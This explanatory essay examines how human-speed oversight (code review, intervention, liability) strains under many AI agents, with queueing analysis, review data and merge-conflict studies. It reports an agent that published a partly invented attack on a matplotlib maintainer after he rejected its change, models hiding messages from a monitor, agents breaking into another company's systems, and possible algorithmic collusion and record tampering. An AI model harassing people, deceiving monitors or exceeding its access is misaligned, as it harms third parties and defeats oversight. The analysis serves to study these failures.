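# AI agents in shared codebases and markets: oversight at human speed and the institutions built on it

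## Agents, shared environments and what human-speed oversight assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. A chatbot that explains a bug to a programmer is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when someone gives it access to the program's files, a way to run the tests and the instruction to fix the bug. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. The person, group or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Lawyers and economists already use this term for people who act through brokers or employees.

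A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Some are designed. In a demonstration that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents running its Claude model worked in parallel on one AI safety problem and shared their findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Others form by accident, as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other in 2011, until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million, according to Hammond and colleagues.

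Those two programs were connected by a shared environment, in which one agent's action changes what the others encounter. Agents in a market affect each other through prices, and agents in a code repository (the store that holds a program's files and the history of every change to them) do so through the code itself. Suppose one agent renames a function while another, working from an hour-old copy, adds a line that calls the function by its old name. Each change works when its author tests it, but the two agents, without ever exchanging a message, have together broken the program.

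Few figures exist on how many agents now work in shared environments, and all of them are self-reported. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the company said that September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the Anthropic post that published the numbers, says the company plans to let independent evaluators verify metrics of this kind.

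An AI laboratory is at the far end of the range. On present evidence, a few organisations have tens of thousands of agents, but most have a handful. In November 2026 Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reported telemetry that the vendor Nudge Security had gathered from its own customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, only about 15% of 501 executives told the consultancy Deloitte that their companies use several agents in a coordinated way on a large scale. The much bigger numbers in circulation are forecasts. Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026) reports the research firm Gartner's April 2026 projection that the average Fortune 500 company would go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025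 to more than 150,000 in 2028.

### Three moments of oversight

People govern repositories and markets through institutions, which are sets of rules, roles and sanctions that determine how actors deal with one another. Code review and competition law are examples. Supervision within these institutions happens at three moments.

Approval comes before the action. For example, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it and either accepts it into the main code or sends it back. Intervention comes during the action, as when an exchange halts trading in a falling share or an engineer stops a faulty update halfway through its release. Answerability comes afterwards and covers investigation, liability and penalties, as when a competition authority establishes that two firms fixed their prices and fines them.

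Two common terms describe the earlier moments. With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. If that person is asleep, the system keeps acting with no one to stop it, whereas a system with a human in the loop would wait.

Anthropic's figures suggest a drift from one arrangement towards the other. The company rates its work on an automation scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. At one level the AI does large parts of a task "under close human direction"; at the next it completes most of the task from a general prompt while a "human supervises", in the wording that Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes. Mint gives the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at the supervised level as 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in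 February. (The fit is loose. The scale measures who does the work, and a supervisor may still have to approve the result.)

Some people in the security industry would move the human even further back. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew (*AI agents learned to talk big in 2026*, 2026) that agents will move too fast for a human in the loop to govern them, and that people should instead sit in or over the loop of the safeguards. This is a vendor's view, and it treats speed and number as one problem, though they need different remedies.

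### What the institutions assume

Human-speed oversight is supervision that works only if a person can read, decide and act before the next consequential step. Code review and the manual halt are of this kind. Answerability is slower by design, but it too grew up around people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, describe the legal and private institutions that support markets as "built by and for human agents". Five assumptions follow from that origin, and they mostly go unstated because human staff and human traders met them without trying:

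1. There are few actors.
2. They act slowly enough for someone to read what they are doing.
3. A known person stands behind each action.
4. Investigators can trust the records.
5. The threat of a sanction changes what the actors do.

Approval depends on there being few actors and on their acting slowly. It also depends a little on knowing the author, because a reviewer who does knows where to look for mistakes. By a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, the number of agents there is a much bigger problem than their speed. If the 30,000 agents made all of August's billion decisions, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds. A person could follow one agent at that pace, perhaps two or three. But giving each of the billion decisions ten seconds' thought would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 17,000 people. Software screens every action at Anthropic before it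 runs, and about 50 cases a week reach a human, according to Mint. Human review of code, however, has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*.

The number of agents matters so much because copying one is cheap. A firm that wants a thousand more programmers has to find and pay them, so the need to supervise them grows only as fast as the firm can hire. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. The copies also share their faults. Hadfield and Koh warn that when the same agent runs within and between many firms, its mistakes need not cancel out as the scattered errors of many different people tend to. Sampling was never designed for identical authors. If the same error is in a hundred changes, a reviewer who samples one may miss it in all of them or catch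 it in all of them, depending on how visible it is.

Intervention depends mainly on agents acting slowly. A person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and reach the switch, all before the harm is done. Extra staff can keep approval workable, at least in principle and at great expense, but they cannot make intervention work when the harmful sequence is over in a second, because adding people does not make anyone react faster. People still have a chance to intervene in incidents that unfold at an intermediate speed. Arvind Parthasarathi, chief executive of the company CYGNVS, told IT Brew that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes". That is ample time for an engineer who is awake and has the authority to shut the agent off, but very little for an organisation that first has to work out whose agent it is.

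An inquiry can hold someone answerable for events that lasted a minute, even if it takes months, provided the other three assumptions hold: the person responsible is known, the records are trustworthy, and sanctions deter the actor. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable.

Human-speed oversight assumes that the person acting is known. Firms register with a state so that others can sue them, and people have legal identities from birth, but Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents lack equivalent infrastructure. This gap already shows inside companies. Help Net Security reports that the agents employees build in project trackers and customer databases often run on the employees' own credentials. As Nudge Security puts it, "Your logs show the employee, not the agent". An investigator therefore can't tell from the log what the employee did and what the software did under the same account.

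That log identifies the right account but misleads about who or what was using it. Hadfield and Koh raise a worse possibility, that agents could erase or falsify records of their own conduct. They cite a theoretical model by Pei (2025) of a community that keeps order by punishing members with bad records. In the model, when members can tamper with the records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, though it can sometimes survive among players who stay for a moderate time. Nobody has measured anything like this among AI agents, but the model shows how much this kind of punishment depends on reliable records.

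Deterrence fails at two points, the agent and the principal it acts for. A fine does not deter an agent that owns nothing, and because developers cannot be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing, they cannot say what loss it would act to avoid. The principal does own things, but Hadfield and Koh find that the law limits when it can be held liable. Few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and the ordinary rules of agency limit a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Those rules suit an employee with a job description much better than an agent told only to "go make $1 million", because almost anything that agent does might count as within its authority and almost nothing as foreseeable. The threat of sanctions can still deter principals who know they will have to pay, which is an argument for changing the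 liability rules rather than giving up on them.

### How agents fail together

All five assumptions concern a supervisor looking at one actor at a time. But some harms, as with the renamed function, arise only from interactions between actors who would each pass inspection. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, sort these harms into three failure modes according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

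Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goals fail to achieve them. To illustrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. A second model described the road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The experiment was small, and the researchers chose rules that would conflict, but each trained copy followed its own rule correctly and would have passed a test on its own. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another.

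Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict, which arises when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with one outcome although another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. For example, an AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the others, which helps the user but leaves everyone else worse off. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested in 2024, even the most advanced sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Once one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves. Those models are old now, but Hammond and colleagues note that more capable agents may make this sort of failure worse, because the conflict comes from the agents' goals, and more skilled agents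 pursue those goals more effectively.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. The standard example is the German petrol market, where profit margins rose after competing filling stations adopted pricing algorithms. Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they only react to one another. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for agents whose communication may look nothing like a human conversation. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message to another in innocuous text while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, even though the overseer was software that read every word at full speed. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 never did.

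Testing agents one at a time will not reveal failures like these. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation. A survey of safety benchmarks, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), argues that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion or cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through connected agents.

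Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can cause any of the three failures: information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), network effects (a small change in who deals with whom alters the whole group's behaviour), selection pressures (competition and training reward bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents create feedback loops as they adapt to one another), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security (attacks that are possible only because there are many agents).

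The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the taxonomy, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training (Ghaffary, Bloomberg, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

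## Code review when changes arrive faster than people can read them

Code review is the easiest kind of approval to study, because a repository records who proposed each change, who looked at it and how long that took. A programmer or an agent edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows the new lines next to the old ones with a note on the change's purpose. Software builds the program and runs its tests, and then one or more colleagues read the change. They may ask questions or request corrections, and the author revises the change until a reviewer approves it. Someone then merges it into the main code. If the change breaks something, anyone on the team can open another pull request, called a revert, to undo it.

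*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners with experience of AI-written pull requests, lists a reviewer's tasks: working out the author's intent, assessing the risks, asking for clarification, weighing the tests and deciding whether the project can safely take the change. Nearly all of this is reading and thinking, which tools that write code faster don't speed up.

People usually name finding defects as the first purpose of code review, but review also spreads knowledge of the code. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, asks how the engineer on call is supposed to debug a change at 2 a.m. if even its author can't explain why it works. Review also establishes responsibility, since a named person has looked at the change and agreed to it. A human reviewer serves all three purposes by reading the change,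 so teams seldom need to distinguish them. An AI reviewer might catch as many defects as a colleague would, but no colleague would then have learnt about the code or taken responsibility for approving it.

### Review as a queue

OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) uses it as an example of a queue where work arrives faster than it leaves, and argues that enlarging such a queue does not help.

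The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows why. Suppose changes arrive at an average rate λ and a reviewer can deal with them at an average rate μ, both per day. The share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up, the utilisation, is λ/μ. If changes arrive at random moments and the time each one needs also varies at random (exponentially, in the textbook version), the mean time a change spends in the system, waiting and reading together, is

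W = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can read ten changes a day and five arrive, the average change takes a fifth of a day to get through review. With nine arriving it takes a whole day, and with nine and a half, two days. At ten the formula no longer applies, because the backlog never settles and tends to keep growing. Delay therefore rises slowly at first, then sharply as reviewers near capacity. A team whose reviewers are 20% busy can double its output with little extra delay, but a team at 45% that does the same will face long delays because its reviewers will be 90% busy.

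Real review departs from the model in many ways. For example, reviewers take urgent changes out of order and hurry when they see a backlog. But such details don't change the shape of the curve, which is flat for a long way and then very steep.

The rate at which changes arrive, λ, used to stay below the rate at which people can review them, μ, mostly because writing code took work. Ronacher says that writing code usually took more work than reviewing it, and that in teams where everyone did both, nobody felt a need to write more slowly. With agents, one person can raise λ with very little effort, but μ still depends on how fast people read.

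### One company's doubled output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026, revised November 2026) followed one company through this change. The unnamed company sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used which AI tool and how much.

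The study estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, reaching roughly one and a half times the old level under the strictest controls for changes over calendar time. The raw figure doubled, from 21 pull requests per active developer per month to 44, but only in the tenth month. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

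The figures on review have weaker support. They are a single series from one company, with no control group, and He and colleagues present them only as descriptive. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest, so the researchers regard its output gains as an upper bound for the industry. A firm with older code and a tighter budget would presumably put less pressure on its reviewers.

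Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The effect on the queue depends on how busy reviewers were at the start, which He and colleagues did not measure. Suppose a reviewer can read ten changes a day and starts at 45% utilisation. Arrivals would then rise from 4.5 to 9.3 a day, which is 93% utilisation, and the average time a change spends in the system would rise from under a fifth of a day to about 1.4 days, nearly eight times as long. If reviewers had started at 50%, the same growth would have taken them past 100%, and the queue would never clear.

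When reviewers are this close to full capacity, small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the estimated delay. The eightfold figure assumes that each reviewer has a separate queue. If they all share one queue, the delay grows about fivefold. Rounding the growth in load per reviewer to 2.0, as He and colleagues do, gives 90% utilisation and a delay five and a half times the old one. The eightfold figure is at least as likely to be too low, because it assumes that a change takes as long to read as it used to, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. At 93% utilisation, an 8% rise in reading time is enough to make changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, so the queue would keep growing.

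Delays came nowhere near an eightfold increase. When a queue has more work than it can handle, some combination of three things happens: changes wait longer, reviewers spend less effort on each one, or changes bypass the reviewers. The model describes a team that permits only delay, but this company also permitted thinner review and bypass.

Among pull requests that received a substantive human review, meaning one with a written comment, the slowest tenth took longer after volume rose. He et al. measured the time from the first commit (the first saved piece of the change) to merge or closure. Before the rise in volume, a tenth of these pull requests took more than about 63 hours. That threshold reached 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, but only because fewer of them were receiving substantive review.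 AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, without more rounds of revision.

Teams handled the rest of the increase by reviewing less thoroughly or skipping human review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive one fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests and 100 reviewers. The counts are approximate because the shares are rounded and their starting months may not exactly match those of the volume figures.

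| | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Reviewers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Pull requests with a substantive human review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Pull requests with silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Pull requests with no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Substantively reviewed pull requests per reviewer | 0.39 | 0.43 | 1.1 times |

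Each reviewer did about as much careful work as before, perhaps a tenth more. Reviewers approved the extra pull requests without comment or did not review them at all. Only 16% of all pull requests lacked an automated review, so at least half of those that no human reviewed had one. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes skipped human review because of policy, not only because reviewers were tired.

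The pattern does not seem limited to this company, though the other evidence is thinner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites telemetry that the vendor Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time reviewing each one. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it stands to gain from the finding that firms are measuring the wrong thing, but its results point in the same direction as those of He and colleagues.

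### Why approvals go silent

Research on how people work with machines offers two explanations for the silent approvals. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from repeated requests for approval. He and colleagues cite two standard human-factors works, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Lee and See (2004), for the warning that people gradually come to rely too much on a system they supervise when they cannot keep up with it.

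The company's records fit fatigue better than bias towards AI authors. The volume of changes seems to have made reviews of all changes less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if people have a fairly fixed amount of attention. People were just as likely to review AI-authored changes as others and left about 9% more comments on them, whereas reviewers who simply trusted AI-written code more should have scrutinized it less.

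An approval without comments does not prove that review failed, because a reviewer who reads a sound change carefully and finds nothing to say leaves the same record as one who approves it without reading it. People may also review a change less carefully when they see that a bot has already reviewed it, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. A comparison between AI-authored and other changes would not reveal this bias.

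Automated reviewers are attractive because their service rate, μ, is practically unlimited. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a paper on GitHub's Copilot reviewer, notes that such a reviewer costs almost nothing per change, handles many changes at once and responds within seconds or minutes. But it also hypothesizes that AI review will slow down rule-based bots' pull requests, which are often large and unfocused, so quick feedback may not lead to a quick decision.

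It is doubtful so far that AI review relieves human reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and four-fifths of those did so at least half the time. Users reported slightly more trouble with the volume of reviews than non-users (a correlation of 0.16). Some of them probably turned to AI because they were overloaded, and a survey at one point in time can't separate that from AI's effect on their workload. Still, if AI gave enough relief to solve the problem, a sample of this size should have shown some sign of it.

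Ronacher argues that if a machine writes the code, a machine should review it at the same time. Any code that reaches a person has then already passed the most critical review the best machine can give, so it is hard to say what the person adds. In the extreme case he imagines, machines turn customers' complaints into fixes overnight, other machines review the fixes, and people rubber-stamp them in the morning.

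### The case that the lost review was not needed

A manager at the company could find these results reassuring. If review had been catching serious defects, cutting it back should have let more of them through and forced the team to undo more changes. Instead, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 at the April 2026 level of AI use, but pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their own changes after merging them. In the seven days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

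The idea that review catches few bugs is also older than AI agents. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford published a conference paper called *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* in 2015, which He and colleagues cite. The company may also have let only the safest changes skip human review. If so, it gave up the least valuable reviews, which could explain the steady revert rates.

This reply deserves to be taken seriously, and against the crudest fear, that quality would collapse once people stopped reading everything, it seems to me to be right. (The merge rate, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, is weaker support. It slipped from 91% to 85%, and in any case a looser gate lets more through by definition.)

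But a revert only happens when someone soon notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Counting reverts therefore misses security holes that attackers have not yet found and bugs that programmers repair with a new change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old defects or new ones introduced by AI. They note that their measures also miss incidents and maintainability, among other things, and conclude that they found no sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out some harm.

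Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle the question. Faros AI reports a 9% rise in bugs, which is small next to a 98% rise in merged changes. Osmani reports that incidents per pull request are up by about 24%, but his numbers are secondhand, and the two sets of figures measure different things at different firms.

More importantly, reverts measure only defects, while review also spread knowledge of the code and made particular people responsible for it. If the number of changes that no colleague has read grows ninefold, there is also more code that only one person understands, or that nobody understands if an agent wrote it and its user skimmed it. This causes no trouble until something breaks or the author leaves. It may even hold down the revert rate, since people who do not know the code are slower to notice that it is wrong. Automatic approval also leaves the company as a whole answerable,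 but no particular person. Ronacher compares this to the textile industry after mechanisation, when the individual weaver no longer answered for a bad piece of cloth and the factory replaced it. That worked well enough for cloth, but whether it works for software depends on what the software does. A team that lets changes through without a human reader ought at least to decide beforehand which ones, as He and colleagues recommend.

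### Strangers' agents and unpaid maintainers

The company had a reason to keep merging because its target was based on the number of merges. An open-source project, by contrast, gains nothing from a larger number of pull requests in itself. Anyone can propose a change, and the reviewers are often volunteers. Maintainers can't hire more reviewers to keep up, but they can refuse pull requests.

The problem is clearest with large contributions. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it, not necessarily because the code was bad. They also found reviewing AI-written code more tiring than reviewing a person's.

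Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, explains in its policy how ordinary courtesy adds to the burden on reviewers. Maintainers are used to giving patient, detailed feedback to contributors who have plainly worked hard. With a language model, a contributor can produce text that looks like hard work with almost no effort, and maintainers still feel pressed to answer it with the same care. The mistakes in such text are also hard to track down.

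Ronacher argues that when work arrives faster than it can be completed, only slowing the senders and dropping some of the work can keep a system running. The open-source project Pi does both. It automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust, and occasionally stops accepting outside contributions altogether for a while. These measures protect the maintainers immediately, but they hurt newcomers most, who have had no chance to earn trust.

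Most of the written policies are milder. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a widely used tool for building websites, lets contributors use any software, provided that they read everything it produces before asking anyone else to and can answer questions about it during review. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, the library that most numerical work in Python relies on, forbids agents to write and submit code on their own, and requires a human to check the code and submit it. Linebender asks for disclosure in advance but does not ban agents, because they can produce good code. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers to program, bars agents from the organisation's repositories, except for its own routine automation.

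These rules all require someone to read the code before a maintainer does. This makes sense because the work of writing code used to limit how many changes a stranger could send, and a duty to read and understand the code puts some of that work back on the person who wants the change. Osmani proposes much the same for companies, asking authors to state briefly what the change is for, provide proof that it works, and say how risky it is, which parts AI wrote and where the reviewer should look.

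Rules on AI-assisted contributions are hard to enforce because a maintainer cannot see whether a contributor has read the code. In its *Contributing guide*, Matplotlib asks everyone who opens a pull request to say whether they used AI, and warns that it will reject low-value contributions it believes to be AI-generated, though it cannot confirm how they were made. Such rules work on people who are willing to follow them, and on agents that look up the rules first or whose owners have told them to comply.

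### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is Python's best-known plotting library, with around 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, one of its volunteers, recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that in early 2026 they were struggling with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. They had begun to require that a human take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood the change.

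On 10 February an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, opened a pull request to replace one array function with a faster one. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes its first attempt. A script replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the automated build failed almost immediately because the two functions are not interchangeable for every shape of array. The agent then limited the change to three places where it judged the swap safe, and reported a time saving of 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18.

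Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was labelled "good first issue" (Willison, 2026), and matplotlib reserves such tasks for newcomers to the project. In response, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and linked to it in the pull request discussion. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), summarised lessons learnt, including "Research is weaponizable". According to Shambaugh, the attack mixed real details with invented ones.

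Along with the abuse, the agent argued that a project should judge code on its merits and not by who sent it. This would be hard to answer if review were only for finding defects. By the agent's account, Shambaugh had himself merged a similar improvement with a smaller gain, and nobody had claimed that the agent's final version was faulty. But matplotlib had set the task aside for newcomers, not for the few microseconds it would save. Its guide says that such issues exist to bring in people who may stay and help run the project, and that it will close AI-generated solutions to them for that reason. When an agent solves one, no newcomer can learn from it, and the project has one potential maintainer fewer. The rule also takes little effort to apply, since checking who sent a change is much faster than checking whether 52 substitutions, or three, are safe.

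The refusal took more work than the rule suggests. Shambaugh spent hours that same day drafting a public reply because he feared that other people, or other agents, would find the accusations and believe them. Closing a pull request saves a maintainer work only if the sender accepts the decision, and an agent can keep producing objections as easily as it produces code.

It remains uncertain how large a part a human played in the attack. Activity data that Shambaugh later published show the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it does not show who had the idea for the attack. The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and said the whole thing had been a kind of social experiment. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the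 operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work, had not read the attack before it appeared, and mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to back down when it was right, along with permission for the agent to edit the file. It contained no instruction to harass anyone. No one can verify any of this, and the operator had good reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as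 an AI.

If the most likely version is true, two people were in a position to approve what the agent did. Shambaugh used his authority, and the code never entered matplotlib. The operator had the easier job, with one agent to watch, reports arriving unasked and no overwhelming queue, and gave it up in five words. "Approval fatigue" may be too generous a term, since the operator never seems to have wanted to approve anything, but the result was the same, and a stranger suffered the consequences.

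The agent published an apology but kept sending changes to other projects, and its operator left it running for six days after the attack. Matplotlib's maintainers could close its pull requests, but they could not switch it off and did not know whose computer it was on. It stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator, whose name he still did not know, to shut it down.

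## Many agents changing the same code at once

A reviewer normally reads one change at a time. When two changes work separately but not together, as with the renamed function, a reviewer who reads them carefully a day apart has no particular reason to reject either. The number of combinations that could go wrong also grows much faster than the number of changes.

### What a merge can and cannot detect

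Git, the software behind most code repositories, lets each programmer or agent work on a branch, a separate line of versions that starts from some state of the main code. Changes on one branch don't affect the others until someone merges them. To merge two branches, Git finds the latest version that both descend from, called the merge base, and does a three-way merge, which compares the base with the current version of each branch. If only one branch changed a passage, or both changed it in the same way, Git keeps the change. If they changed it differently, Git stops and a programmer or agent has to choose. Git needs the base because, when one branch has a line that the other lacks, only the base shows whether the first branch added the line or the second deleted it.

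*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. A textual conflict is the kind that Git detects and that programmers usually call a merge conflict. A build conflict occurs when the texts combine but the program no longer compiles, for example because one change adds a required input to a function and the other adds a call without it. In a semantic conflict, the combined program builds and runs but does the wrong thing.

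*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example of a semantic conflict in a program that reads and writes prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of every price already looked up, and changes the existing update function to delete a price's copy when that price changes. A second agent, starting from the same code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. The edits touch different lines, so Git merges them cleanly. Then a customer looks up an item at 100, the new function cuts the price to 80, and the next customer still sees 100 because nothing deleted the cached copy. Each agent's own tests pass. The failure occurs only when both changes are present, so neither agent had any reason to test for it.

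### How often agents' changes collide

Xu and colleagues' figures on textual conflicts, published in July 2026, come from 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 repositories on GitHub, the main host for open-source code. Of these pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. Only 40.2% of the repositories had any such overlap, and just 0.5% of the 580,913 overlapping pairs came from two different products. The data come from earlier versions of these agents, and OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests.

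To see how many would conflict, Xu and colleagues sampled one pair per repository within each group, fetched both branches and had Git merge them. Of the 716 pairs they could still try to merge, conflicts occurred in 19.8% of those from the same agent product and 41.7% of those from different products. In about 42% of the conflicts, one pull request deleted a file that the other edited, or both created the same file with different contents. The study covers only agents' pull requests, so it does not show whether people working at the same pace would have fewer conflicts.

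The gap between same-agent and cross-agent pairs is weaker evidence than it looks that mixing vendors causes conflicts. In October, the same three researchers, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), re-examined it in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, which introduced MergeGym, a benchmark for coordinating agents' pull requests. In the 60 repositories that had both kinds of pairs, the conflict rate was 28.3% for same-agent pairs and 43.3% for cross-agent pairs, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078). Some products also conflict often with themselves, and the mix of products in the sample would alone predict a cross-agent rate of 37.4%. The researchers therefore do not claim that mixing vendors causes conflicts.

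Potential conflicts grow faster than the number of open changes because any two changes can conflict. With k changes open there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten changes make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If the 19.8% rate held for every pair, ten open changes would produce roughly nine conflicts and twenty roughly 38. Slow human review keeps more changes open, because the average number open is the number arriving per day times the days each one stays open. If three times as many arrive and each stays open as long as before, there are about nine times as many pairs.

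That calculation assumes that the average conflict rate also applies to the busiest repositories, where k is largest, though it does not assume that conflicts are independent. The rate may be lower in those repositories. The sample gave a quiet repository the same weight as one with thousands of pairs, and only 7.4% of the 577,045 pairs in MergeGym's much larger collection had any edited file in common. Conflicts probably also cluster, because a change that reorganises half the files will conflict with nearly every other open change.

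Two pull requests can conflict even when they edit different files. In 79 of the 167 textual conflicts that Subramanian and colleagues examined (47.3%), the two pull requests had no edited file in common. This happens because a merge compares both branches with the last version they share, called the merge base. Suppose branch A starts from Monday's main code and edits a file of prices. On Wednesday someone else merges a different edit to the same lines into the main code, and on Thursday an agent starts branch B from there and edits only the login page. Merging A and B compares both with Monday's version. B includes Wednesday's edit, so the price file conflicts even though B's author never touched it. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 such pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. Many of the measured conflicts may therefore be between an old branch and work already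 in the main code, in which case updating branches frequently would remove them.

Software can find textual conflicts quickly and without human help. In the MergeGym logs, a trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, and 95% took no more than half a second, so software can normally check all 45 pairs in well under a minute. Resolving conflicts is harder. In a pilot on 162 conflicts, the researchers tried three mechanical resolutions for each disputed passage: keeping the earlier version, the later one, or both. Even when they chose the best of the three with hindsight, they reproduced the project's own resolution in only 76.2% of cases.

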